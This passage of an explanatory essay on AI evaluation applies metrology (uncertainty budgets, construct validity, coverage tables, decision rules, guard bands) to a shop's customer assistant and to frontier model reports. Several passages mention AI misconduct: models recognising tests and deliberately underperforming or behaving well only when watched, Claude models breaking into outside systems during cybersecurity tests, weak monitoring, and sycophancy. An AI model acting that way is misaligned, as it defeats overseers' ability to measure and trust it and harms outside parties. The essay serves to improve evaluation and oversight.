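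Recycled questions carry more risk. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 43% took at least some of their questions from existing benchmarks. Newly written questions are safer, unless the developers later use them to tune the assistant. Overlap with the shop's own help pages need not matter if the assistant will also have those pages when it talks to customers.

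Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time to reason. An evaluator who does this badly will underestimate the model. Physical measurements can have one-sided errors too. JCGM describes measuring the height of a column of liquid with a device that is slightly off vertical. A tilt to either side makes the reading too high, so a symmetrical ± would be misleading. Because weak elicitation makes scores too low, a score for a dangerous capability is better treated as a minimum. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

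The test set-up can change a score by more than the width of most confidence intervals. Suppose a model scores 95% on a reasoning test with a set-up adapted to that model, and 65% with the standard one. A sampling interval around either score would not account for the gap, because the two runs measure different things. An average of "80% ± 15" would describe neither. Each score should be reported with its set-up, just as the length of the steel bar should be reported with its temperature. A buyer should look for the score from the set-up closest to their own. Someone who wants to know what the model can do when experts use it should look at the 95%, since for that purpose the 65% understates the model's ability because of weak elicitation.

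A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose the shop's assistant recognised 416 of the 520 adversarial prompts, perhaps because they resembled published ones, and was careful only with those. The other 104 would be the only evidence of how it treats real attackers, and the upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to 2.8%. If it recognised all 520, the test would set no bound. The replies alone don't show how many prompts it recognised, since a careful reply looks the same whether or not it recognised the prompt. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that recognised the test might do worse on purpose, which would also make it look safer than it is.

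Evaluators can put these errors in a budget only if they can estimate their size. JCGM points out that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be part of the stated uncertainty, though it still contributes to the error. To find such effects, JCGM suggests measuring the same quantity by different methods or in different laboratories. The shop could ask a second team to write its own questions and use its own grader. If that team got 70% with a similar uncertainty, the 13-point gap would be about twice the standard uncertainty of the difference, which is enough to suspect that one of the budgets lacks a component. The comparison would not reveal errors that both teams share, such as those caused by a model recognising every test.

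Mistakes don't belong in the uncertainty budget either. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one test because the test script made every request fail, and the right response was to correct the script rather than widen the interval.

### Construct validity

Even without any of these errors, the score might not measure the property it is named for. How well a test measures its intended property is called its construct validity. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, and a metric that scores the task. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. A weak link between any two of these can undermine the conclusion,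 even if the benchmark contains many problems.

To see how well benchmarks handle these links, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword. A language model and then human reviewers narrowed the 2,189 matches to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and 29 experts answered 21 questions about each one. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

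These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better or worse.

Convenience also shapes what a benchmark measures. At least 27% of the benchmarks used items partly because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Scores can also depend on skills the benchmark isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which is itself difficult for some models. A model that gets the answer right but misplaces a bracket then receives the same mark as one that gets it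 wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately, and allowing retries so that formatting errors can be told apart from wrong answers.

Another check is whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues adapted both ideas to examine AI benchmarks. Only 35% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena.

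The shop's page labels its 83 correct answers "Quality". They are reasonable evidence of factual correctness, but a correct answer can still be too long to read or miss what the customer needed. The evaluators could test the label by scoring several versions of the assistant and checking whether customers who use the better-scoring versions are less likely to phone the shop afterwards. This would test predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts later performance in real use.

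Comparing scores from different tests adds further validity problems. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. Suppose one team tries each adversarial prompt once and succeeds 5% of the time, while another tries each prompt 20 times and counts a success if any attempt works. With the same model, the same prompts and independent attempts, the second team's rate would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Both figures could have narrow confidence intervals, and a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that the second team had a far stronger attack.

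The same problem arises if one team's grader counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while another's counts only usable harmful instructions. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know that both teams defined an attempt and a success the same way, and that their prompts represent the same threat. If the definitions or threats differ, no statistical test can make the rates comparable.

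### Is an evaluation score a measurement at all?

A metrologist might object to this approach because JCGM wrote its guide primarily for "a well-defined physical quantity" with an essentially unique value. An assistant's quality has no unit, and people disagree about what a good answer is. The vocabulary also states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which are categories without a natural order, such as blood groups. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" look like such categories.

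A share of correct answers is a quantity, even if each answer only gets a label. JCGM includes the counting of entities in measurement, and the evaluators counted 83 of them. JCGM's description of measurement has also broadened. In its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), measurement can be a computational process, and the property of interest can belong to a virtual object or a series of events. But this description still requires comparison with a measurement standard. For harmful replies, the closest thing to a standard is a panel of human judges, who won't always agree.

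*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes accounting for uncertainty in labels by having a classifier give a probability for every category and using these probabilities in later calculations, instead of the single most likely label. This could change how the shop interprets its grader's count of zero harmful replies. If the grader gave each of the 520 replies a 0.2% probability of being harmful, it would label all of them harmless, yet the expected number of harmful replies would be about one. The calculation works only if about one in 500 replies given that probability really is harmful.

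Metrologists have not yet agreed how to express a label's uncertainty as a single number. For a grader that is 90% sure that a reply is harmless, two of the statistics that Bilson and colleagues discuss give uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on nominal properties and calls their uncertainty "examination uncertainty". It still uses the word "measurement" only for quantities.

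Severity levels have an order, but JCGM holds that differences and ratios between such levels have no physical meaning, as with pain on a scale from zero to five. Rabanser and colleagues count a medium-severity violation as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1, which is a value judgement that two medium violations are as bad as one high one. That judgement may be sensible, but an error bar on the resulting score does not cover disagreement about it.

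The framework of Bilson and colleagues doesn't settle such disagreements either. Their case studies involve classifying land from satellite data and detecting an irregular heartbeat from wearable devices. In both, people broadly agree on what the categories mean, and the difficulty is assigning each case to the right one. But two careful people can read the same reply about poisonous glue and disagree about whether it is harmful, even though neither has missed any information.

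The objection is therefore strong against a claim such as "quality: 83% ± 9 points", but much weaker against "the assistant correctly answered 83% of customer questions by the shop's marking scheme, ± 9 points". The evaluators can support the narrower claim with an uncertainty budget. To claim "quality", they also have to argue that the questions and the marking scheme capture what customers need, and they should state that argument beside the number.

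## How should a report state which risks were not measured?

An uncertainty budget covers only tests that were run. Nobody tested whether the shop's assistant would reveal one customer's details to another, so there is no score that could have a margin of error, and the results page has no row for this risk. A manager who reads only that page can't tell that the risk wasn't tested.

Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that NIST is now revising, an organisation first maps its system's risks and then measures them, starting with the most significant. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the steps, includes this outcome under MEASURE 1.1: risks "that will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented".

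A risk that "will not" be measured could be measured with more time and money. For example, the shop could test for privacy leakage next week if someone set up the accounts. A risk that "cannot" be measured may stay unmeasured for years, because nobody has a good method or because the harm is too rare for any feasible number of prompts to rule out. NIST does not define "properly" or say who should be able to read the documentation, so a spreadsheet that only the evaluators can open would arguably be enough. MANAGE 1.4, which covers the risks that remain for buyers and users, also requires only that somebody documents them.

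MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques", or that have no metrics yet. NIST wants organisations to consider ways of tracking these risks by watching for signs of them over time. The shop could count complaints from customers who were shown someone else's order, and search its logs each month for addresses that don't belong to the signed-in customer. However, tracking provides evidence only after some customers have been harmed.

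Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. A report cannot give a score for such a risk, so it should state what people are watching, how often they look, and what they would have to see before acting.

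### What a blank can mean

A missing result can mean that nobody identified the risk, that someone identified it but didn't test for it, that a test was inconclusive, that someone is withholding the result, or that the risk does not apply to this system. These cases look the same in a report that leaves the result blank, but a reader should draw different conclusions from each.

If nobody identified a risk, the reader can judge only how hard the team looked. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) draw on other industries' methods of risk analysis and advise assessors to list credible outcomes even when there is no record of them happening, so as not to overlook rare but severe ones. A developer can also argue openly that its list is good enough, which gives outsiders a claim they can dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026)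 does this in its section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the section's numbered claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient.

When a team has identified a risk but not tested it, the reader's estimate of that risk should normally stay the same. In the terms used earlier for results of zero, the likelihood ratio is 1. But if the team skipped the test because it expected a bad result, the missing result is a warning. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the report explains why the risk wasn't tested.

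Readers can easily mistake an inconclusive test for a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks did not provide one, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone. The model's occasional failures were still informative, and the results fitted a roughly steady trend. METR combined these results with background information and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Readers can accept that judgement, but they should know that it rests partly on evidence other than the test.

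When someone has a result but withholds it, how much the reader can infer depends on why they are withholding it and on whether anyone independent has seen it.

"Not applicable" is the most reassuring of these entries, so the report should give a reason for it. For example, the shop's assistant can't issue a wrong refund because it has no access to payments. Someone could later give it access, so the entry should say that it applies only while the assistant has none.

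### A coverage table

A coverage table lists each identified risk and shows whether and how someone tested it. The one below is for the shop, which also plans to open a French site. The words in brackets in the sixth column rate how well the other evidence supports the conclusion. Wilson and colleagues recommend rating knowledge as strong, moderate or weak to help decision-makers choose between acting now and gathering more data. Careful assessors can still end up with a weak rating if little evidence is available.

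| Risk | Test | Population and languages covered | Result | Reason for any gap | Other evidence relied on | Who will close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 customer questions | Single questions in English | 83 correct (95% interval 74% to 89%) | No French questions written yet | None for French | Customer service lead, before the French site opens |
| Harmful replies to attackers | 520 adversarial prompts, one reply each | Single messages in English | 0 harmful replies (upper bound 0.57%, or about 0.8% allowing for related prompts) | No time for long conversations or repeated attempts | Vendor's jailbreak tests of the underlying model (moderate) | Security lead, within three months |
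| Needless refusals | 30 harmless questions that sound dangerous | Single questions in English | No usable conclusion: two markers disagreed on 11 replies | Marking rules too vague | Few complaints in a staff trial (weak) | Evaluation team, before the next version |
| Revealing one customer's details to another | None | None | Not tested | No test accounts with realistic orders | The database should return only the signed-in customer's orders, but nobody has checked this through the assistant (weak) | Data protection officer, before launch |
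| Help with making weapons | Vendor's test of the underlying model | Unknown to the shop | Withheld by the vendor | Details could help attackers | Statement by an outside reviewer who saw the result (moderate) | Purchasing manager, who will ask the vendor for a summary |
| Wrong charges or refunds | None | None | Not applicable: the assistant has no access to payments | None | List of permissions, which an engineer checked (strong) | Product manager, if the permissions change |

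Only the fourth row was missing from the results page. It shows the manager that the only protection against a leak is a database rule that nobody has tried to get round, though it doesn't show how likely a leak is. The manager could wait for the test, or launch with order look-ups switched off. Switching them off would turn most of the row into "not applicable", but it would also make the assistant less useful.

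A test for a risk may cover only some of the cases where the risk could arise. The shop's 83 correct answers were all to questions in English, so they are little evidence of how well it will answer customers who write in French, and without the third column, the table would omit this limit. A case in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a finding can be stated without the set of cases that were checked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there. That made "three incidents" wrong as a total, but "three incidents in the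 transcripts we scanned" would still have been true. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

The last column should list the person or role responsible for closing the gap, rather than "future work", and preferably a date. When nobody can close a gap, the entry should be "no known method", along with whoever is responsible for watching the risk in the meantime.

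When a decision can't wait for a test, a report can instead give a range of probabilities based on judgement, as Wilson and colleagues describe. The data protection officer might put the chance of at least one leak in the first year at between 2% and 30%, and state that this estimate rests on weak knowledge. Although no experiment supports those figures, they would help a manager more than a blank, which people tend to read as zero. The width of the range also shows how much the shop could learn from a test.

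### Which risks go unmeasured

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for gaps in published reports on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products such as the shop's assistant. The version for a 2026 conference covers 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report on seven topics, from sensitive content to the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

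A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on the topic, 1 if it made only a vague mention such as "our model can exhibit X", 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. About 8% of the developers' release reports covered the labour of labelling and moderation at all.

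Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of models shows how the developers' reports changed:

| Topic | Models released in 2022 (17) | Models released in January to September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Labelling and moderation labour | 0.4 | 0.1 |
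| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Seventeen models is a small number, and the mix of developers changed between the two periods. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. For example, Meta's reports on its early Llama models covered bias well, but its report on the latest release in the study mentioned bias only vaguely.

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly reflects how the team chose and scored its sources. The team found outside studies by searching for papers on each topic and kept only those that had passed peer review, so these studies had plenty to report on it. It scored each developer's report on every topic, including those the report left out. The team also scored only how much the reports disclosed, so a detailed account of a poor test could earn a 3. It excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR because these dealt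 with other risks, such as biological weapons. The study therefore supports a conclusion about social impacts, but reporting on dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models, and the answers included both of the reasons NIST distinguishes for leaving a risk unmeasured, that developers "will not" measure it or that they "cannot". The researchers attribute the gaps in privacy and labelling labour to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation fits environmental costs poorly, because developers used to report them and then largely stopped. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews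 can't show how common these motives are.

Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer can fill the gaps on energy use and labour, because studying them requires data on computing and on how many people did which tasks in which countries.

The privacy scores matter most for the shop. Of the 16 developers in the study's main comparison, Google had the highest average, 1.27, while OpenAI scored 0.47, Anthropic 0.11, and six others zero. The shop is therefore unlikely to find much about privacy in its vendor's report. Even a good privacy result would cover a different risk, because tests of a foundation model check for personal data it memorised in training. The shop's customer records are in its own database, and only the shop can test whether the assistant reveals them to the wrong person.

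### Withheld results and outside reviewers

When a result is too sensitive to publish in full, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends giving trusted bodies such as governments more detail under controls, and telling the developer about the vulnerabilities so that it can fix them. Evaluators who keep a dangerous set of questions private can still publish how they made and checked it, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps add some made-up examples. A coverage table can include these publishable details in entries marked as withheld.

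Readers may not be able to tell whether a developer withheld a result for security reasons or because it was embarrassing. Suppose a developer has 100 results on some risk, and half are bad. If it withholds all 50 bad results, and 10 of the good ones for security reasons, then 83% of the withheld results are bad. If it decides before testing to withhold every result on that risk, 50% of them are bad. A report should therefore state the rule for withholding results and when the developer adopted it.

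Another remedy is an attestation, a statement by an outside reviewer who has seen the withheld material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes one. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also saw five passages that the public version left out.

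An attestation can also show that the public version of a report is too favorable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can learn which part of Anthropic's argument the examples affected, and whether they strengthened or weakened it, without seeing them.

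The terms of that review matter as much as its findings. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Without that statement, readers would not know whether Anthropic's redactions or comments had changed the review.

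In a later project, METR had far more access, but readers could check less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers what was withheld, much as a coverage table shows which tests are missing.

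Reviewers with these rights may disagree with parts of the developer's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Other arrangements give the reviewer less independence. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text.

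Even with a good attestation, the reader has to trust someone's judgement. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards on that basis, because the evidence has to be open to others. The redacted evidence in METR's October assessment supports her concern. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it, so a different reviewer might have reached a different conclusion. An attestation is therefore much better for confirming a simple fact, such as that a test took place and its result was below a stated number, than for settling what mixed evidence means.

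### Objections to listing the gaps

A list of unknowns is, by definition, never complete. NIST allows for this by asking organisations to keep looking for unanticipated risks (MEASURE 3.1) and to have a procedure for responding when a previously unknown one appears (MANAGE 2.3). A long coverage table can still make readers think the list is complete. Stating who compiled the list, from what sources and when, helps to reduce this problem.

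A team can also estimate roughly how many risks it has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups at the shop list risks separately, one finding 20 and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's risks. If it also found half of all the risks, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five were missed. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to overlook the same obscure risks.

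Disclaimers can also turn into boilerplate, and the reports that Reuel and colleagues gave a score of 1 suggest that many already have. A sentence such as "the model may produce biased content" could appear in any report about any model. A specific entry such as "Nobody has tested whether the assistant reveals one customer's orders to another" is more useful, because a reader can check six months later whether the data protection officer ran the test. Including the date each gap first appeared would also help, since an entry unchanged through four versions shows that nobody is working on it. A company can still fill in the table carelessly, and Reuel and colleagues warn that drawing attention to gaps could encourage superficial compliance.

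A list of gaps could help attackers, depending on how detailed it is. An attacker who reads that the shop hasn't tested for privacy leakage learns little, because getting other people's data out of a shop is an obvious thing to try. But one who reads that the filter does not check messages in French would probably know how to get past it. The public table can name the category of risk, while the details go to the people who can fix the problem. In a few cases even the category may reveal too much, and then an outside reviewer should at least confirm that the full table exists and that the public one omits something.

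Liability is harder to deal with, because a coverage table is a written record that the company knew of an untested risk and launched anyway, and a customer's lawyer could quote it. People who worry about this may leave out the row or avoid looking for the risk. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that fear of legal and reputational harm does discourage disclosure, and they suggest safe harbours, legal rules that would protect companies that report in good faith. Leaving out a gap gives only limited protection, though, because the company's emails may show that it knew. Until safe harbours exist, the shop's safest course is to run the privacy test before launch, or to record why it judged the launch acceptable without one.

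## What does a pass or fail mark mean, and how is it misread?

The shop's results page shows a green tick beside "83 of 100 answers correct". The tick depends on a threshold, an estimate of the uncertainty and a decision rule, which states how to turn a result and its uncertainty into a verdict. The page gives none of these. Suppose the threshold was 80%. The assistant would pass if the evaluators only required a score above 80%, but not if they required the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%, because the interval starts at 74%.

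Laboratories have the same problem when they certify a grocery scale or test a sample of waste water. Metrologists call this work conformity assessment, and a 2012 JCGM guide shows how to calculate the probability that an item meets a requirement, given the measurement. The shop's uncertainty budget put the combined standard uncertainty at 4.5 points, so the 80% threshold, 3 points below the score, is 3 ÷ 4.5 = 0.67 standard uncertainties away. If the errors are normally distributed and the evaluators knew little about the assistant beforehand, there is a 75% probability that its true accuracy is at least 80%, but the tick would look the same if that probability were 51% or 99.9%.

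### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose the shop later runs 2,000 independent adversarial prompts and sets a limit of 1% harmful replies. The evaluators calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate, as they did for the result of zero, and a 95% lower bound in the same way from the other side. They could then use any of these rules:

- Simple acceptance: the assistant passes if the observed rate is no higher than 1%, which allows 20 harmful replies.
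- Guarded acceptance: it passes only if the upper bound is below 1%.
- Guarded rejection: it fails only if the lower bound is above 1%.

| Harmful replies | Observed rate | Lower and upper bounds | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6% | 0.35% and 0.97% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 14 | 0.7% | 0.42% and 1.09% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 24 | 1.2% | 0.83% and 1.68% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
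| 30 | 1.5% | 1.08% and 2.03% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With 14 or 24 harmful replies, the verdict depends on the rule. The evaluators can avoid this by combining the two guarded rules into a three-way verdict: pass for up to 12 harmful replies, inconclusive for 13 to 28, and fail for 29 or more. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, also describes a four-way version, in which 14 harmful replies would be a "conditional pass" and 24 a "conditional fail". The chemistry network Eurachem added rules for conditional or inconclusive results in the second edition of its guide.

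After an inconclusive verdict, the manager still has to decide what to do. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rules for this, so the shop has to choose its own. Rerunning the test until the assistant passes is risky because each run is another chance to pass by luck. An assistant with a harm rate of exactly 1% has about a 4% chance of passing one such test under guarded acceptance, and about an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. The evaluators should fix the number of tests in advance, or pool all the results and use a method designed for checking the data repeatedly.

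Evaluators should also set the pass/fail rule before testing. ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring begins, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing 14 harmful replies can therefore decide whether the model passes.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict is either a false acceptance, which means passing something that doesn't meet the requirement, or a false rejection, which means failing something that does. JCGM calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people who usually suffer from each. Under simple acceptance, either probability can be as high as 50% when the result is very close to the threshold.

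A guard band is a margin between the threshold and the value actually required to pass. In the test with 2,000 prompts, it runs from 0.6% to the limit of 1%. Laboratories often set its width as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty *U*, the margin that gives about 95% coverage. For the shop's quality score, *U* was 9 points. Applying the guard bands that ILAC lists to a threshold of 80%, and treating *U* as constant, gives these requirements:

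| Guard band | Score needed to pass | Chance that a passing assistant is really below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple acceptance) | 80% | Up to 50% |
| 0.83 *U* | 87.5% | Up to 5% |
| *U* | 89% | Up to 2.5% |
| 1.5 *U* | 93.5% | Up to 0.16% |
| 3 *U* | 107% | Less than one in a million |

No assistant, however good, could meet the last requirement, because a test of only 100 questions is too imprecise to provide that level of assurance.

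Reducing the consumer's risk with a guard band increases the producer's risk. In the test with 2,000 prompts, a guard band lowers the chance of passing an assistant with a true harm rate of 1.2%, which is over the limit, from 24% to about 0.5%. But it also lowers the chance of passing an assistant with a true rate of 0.8%, which is within the limit, from 87% to 19%. More prompts reduce both errors. With 20,000, the assistant with the 0.8% rate would pass about 90% of the time even with a guard band, so a developer who thinks a guarded rule is unfair can often get a fairer result by paying for a larger test.

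The guard band can also go on the other side of the threshold. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only at measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. This rule protects drivers from false accusations, the error the police most want to avoid. A launch rule that fails an AI system only on clear evidence of harm gives the developer the same benefit of the doubt and leaves users to bear the risk.

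ILAC holds that the recipient of a verdict takes the risk that it is wrong, because the recipient specifies the rule. This works for a factory that sends its gauges to a laboratory, but less well for AI models, since developers often choose the test, the threshold and the rule, while the users who would suffer from a false acceptance chose none of them. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, so a report should state who made it.

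Some pass/fail rules control only the average risk that a system that passes is over the limit. A certifier using such a rule could truthfully state that no more than 2% of the systems it passes are over the limit, because most of them are far below it. But ILAC warns that an individual item that passes can still have close to a 50% chance of being over, so a buyer who wants to know about one system needs that system's own result.

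### What readers wrongly infer from a mark

A pass means that the harm rate is probably below 1% on prompts like those in the test, and that somebody had already decided 1% was acceptable. People often misread it as "safe", but the assistant that passed the strictest of the three rules gave 12 harmful replies. The rule also treats the count of harmful replies as correct. JCGM assumes that evaluators have corrected all recognised significant systematic effects before they apply a decision rule. If the shop's grader catches only 90% of harmful replies, the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.97% to 1.08%, which is above the 1% limit, and the pass becomes inconclusive.

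A related mistake is to treat a failure to detect something as evidence that it is absent. Suppose a report says "no significant increase in harmful replies" after an update, and the old and new versions gave 12 and 20 harmful replies to 2,000 prompts each. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, but the data are compatible with a doubled harm rate. To conclude that the update did no harm, the evaluators would have to show that the upper bound on the increase is below a limit they had already decided was tolerable.

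A pass or fail mark makes a near miss look like a different kind of result from a pass. If one assistant gives 12 harmful replies and another 14, guarded acceptance passes the first and fails the second. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of two or more between equally safe assistants. A buyer who picks the first because it passed is choosing almost at random, and may be giving up a real advantage, such as a higher quality score.

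A verdict can also go out of date. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in April, a tick from March describes an assistant that no longer exists, but the tick stays on the page until somebody removes it. The tick is also out of date if the system passed as a drafting aid for employees and the shop now lets it answer customers directly. ILAC explains that accredited laboratories have to state which results a verdict applies to, which specification the item met and which rule they used. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also ask for the exact version tested and the safeguards that were active. An evaluator can use this information to set an expiry rule, so that a change of model, instructions or filters cancels the tick until someone repeats the test.

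Finally, a column of green marks gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a report contains 20 upper bounds for 20 kinds of harm, each with a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a reader who relies on all 20 bounds together has much less than 95% confidence. The chance that at least one pass is false may be lower, because a true rate can exceed its bound and still be below the limit. For example, a category with a bound of 0.3% might have a true rate of 0.4%.

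Evaluators can restore the joint confidence by raising each bound's confidence level to 99.75%. With 2,000 prompts per category and a limit of 1%, a category could then have at most eight harmful replies and still pass, instead of 12. This makes false rejection more likely. Even with a maximum of 12, an assistant with a true harm rate of 0.5% in every category would pass all 20 less than 1% of the time. Passes in every category from tests of this size are therefore a reason to ask whether the evaluators used a guard band.

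### Experiments on how people read verdicts

The best evidence on pass-or-fail thinking concerns the p-value. This is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Scientists conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which turns a continuous measure into a pass or a fail.

*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) tested whether training in statistics protects people from reading evidence this way. One question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, with a p-value of 0.025, and asked which drug a patient should prefer to maximise the chance of recovery. On those data alone, drug A is the better choice whatever the p-value, which affects only how sure one can be. The statisticians in the study, who according to Massive Science had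 all published in a leading statistics journal, still tended to judge the evidence by whether p was below 0.05.

Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, measured the size of this effect. They showed 113 researchers the results of fictional drug trials and asked how confident they were that the drug worked, on a scale from 0 to 1. When p rose from 0.04 to 0.06, a small change in the evidence, average confidence fell by 0.19 if the results were shown as a written p-value and confidence interval. It fell by 0.23 with an ordinary drawing of the interval, so replacing the verdict with an interval did not solve the problem. It fell by only 0.10 when the interval's edges faded out gradually. The effect was largest among researchers in statistics and machine learning. Reactions varied widely, and the participants were volunteers judging fictional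 trials, so the exact figures may not carry over to managers reading an AI report.

Studies of labels on AI systems give a more mixed picture. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people, and found that a certification label could increase trust and willingness to use AI. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such effect. In that study, 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some heard that an agency had certified it, some that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and others heard neither. Trust was nearly the same in all these groups, although a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust substantially, even though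 one outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's quality.

Warnings also seem to affect opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants on a sycophantic AI system, one that tells users what they want to hear. A label that disclosed the sycophancy lowered people's trust in the system by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed them. A basic label that only identified the system as an AI made no detectable difference.

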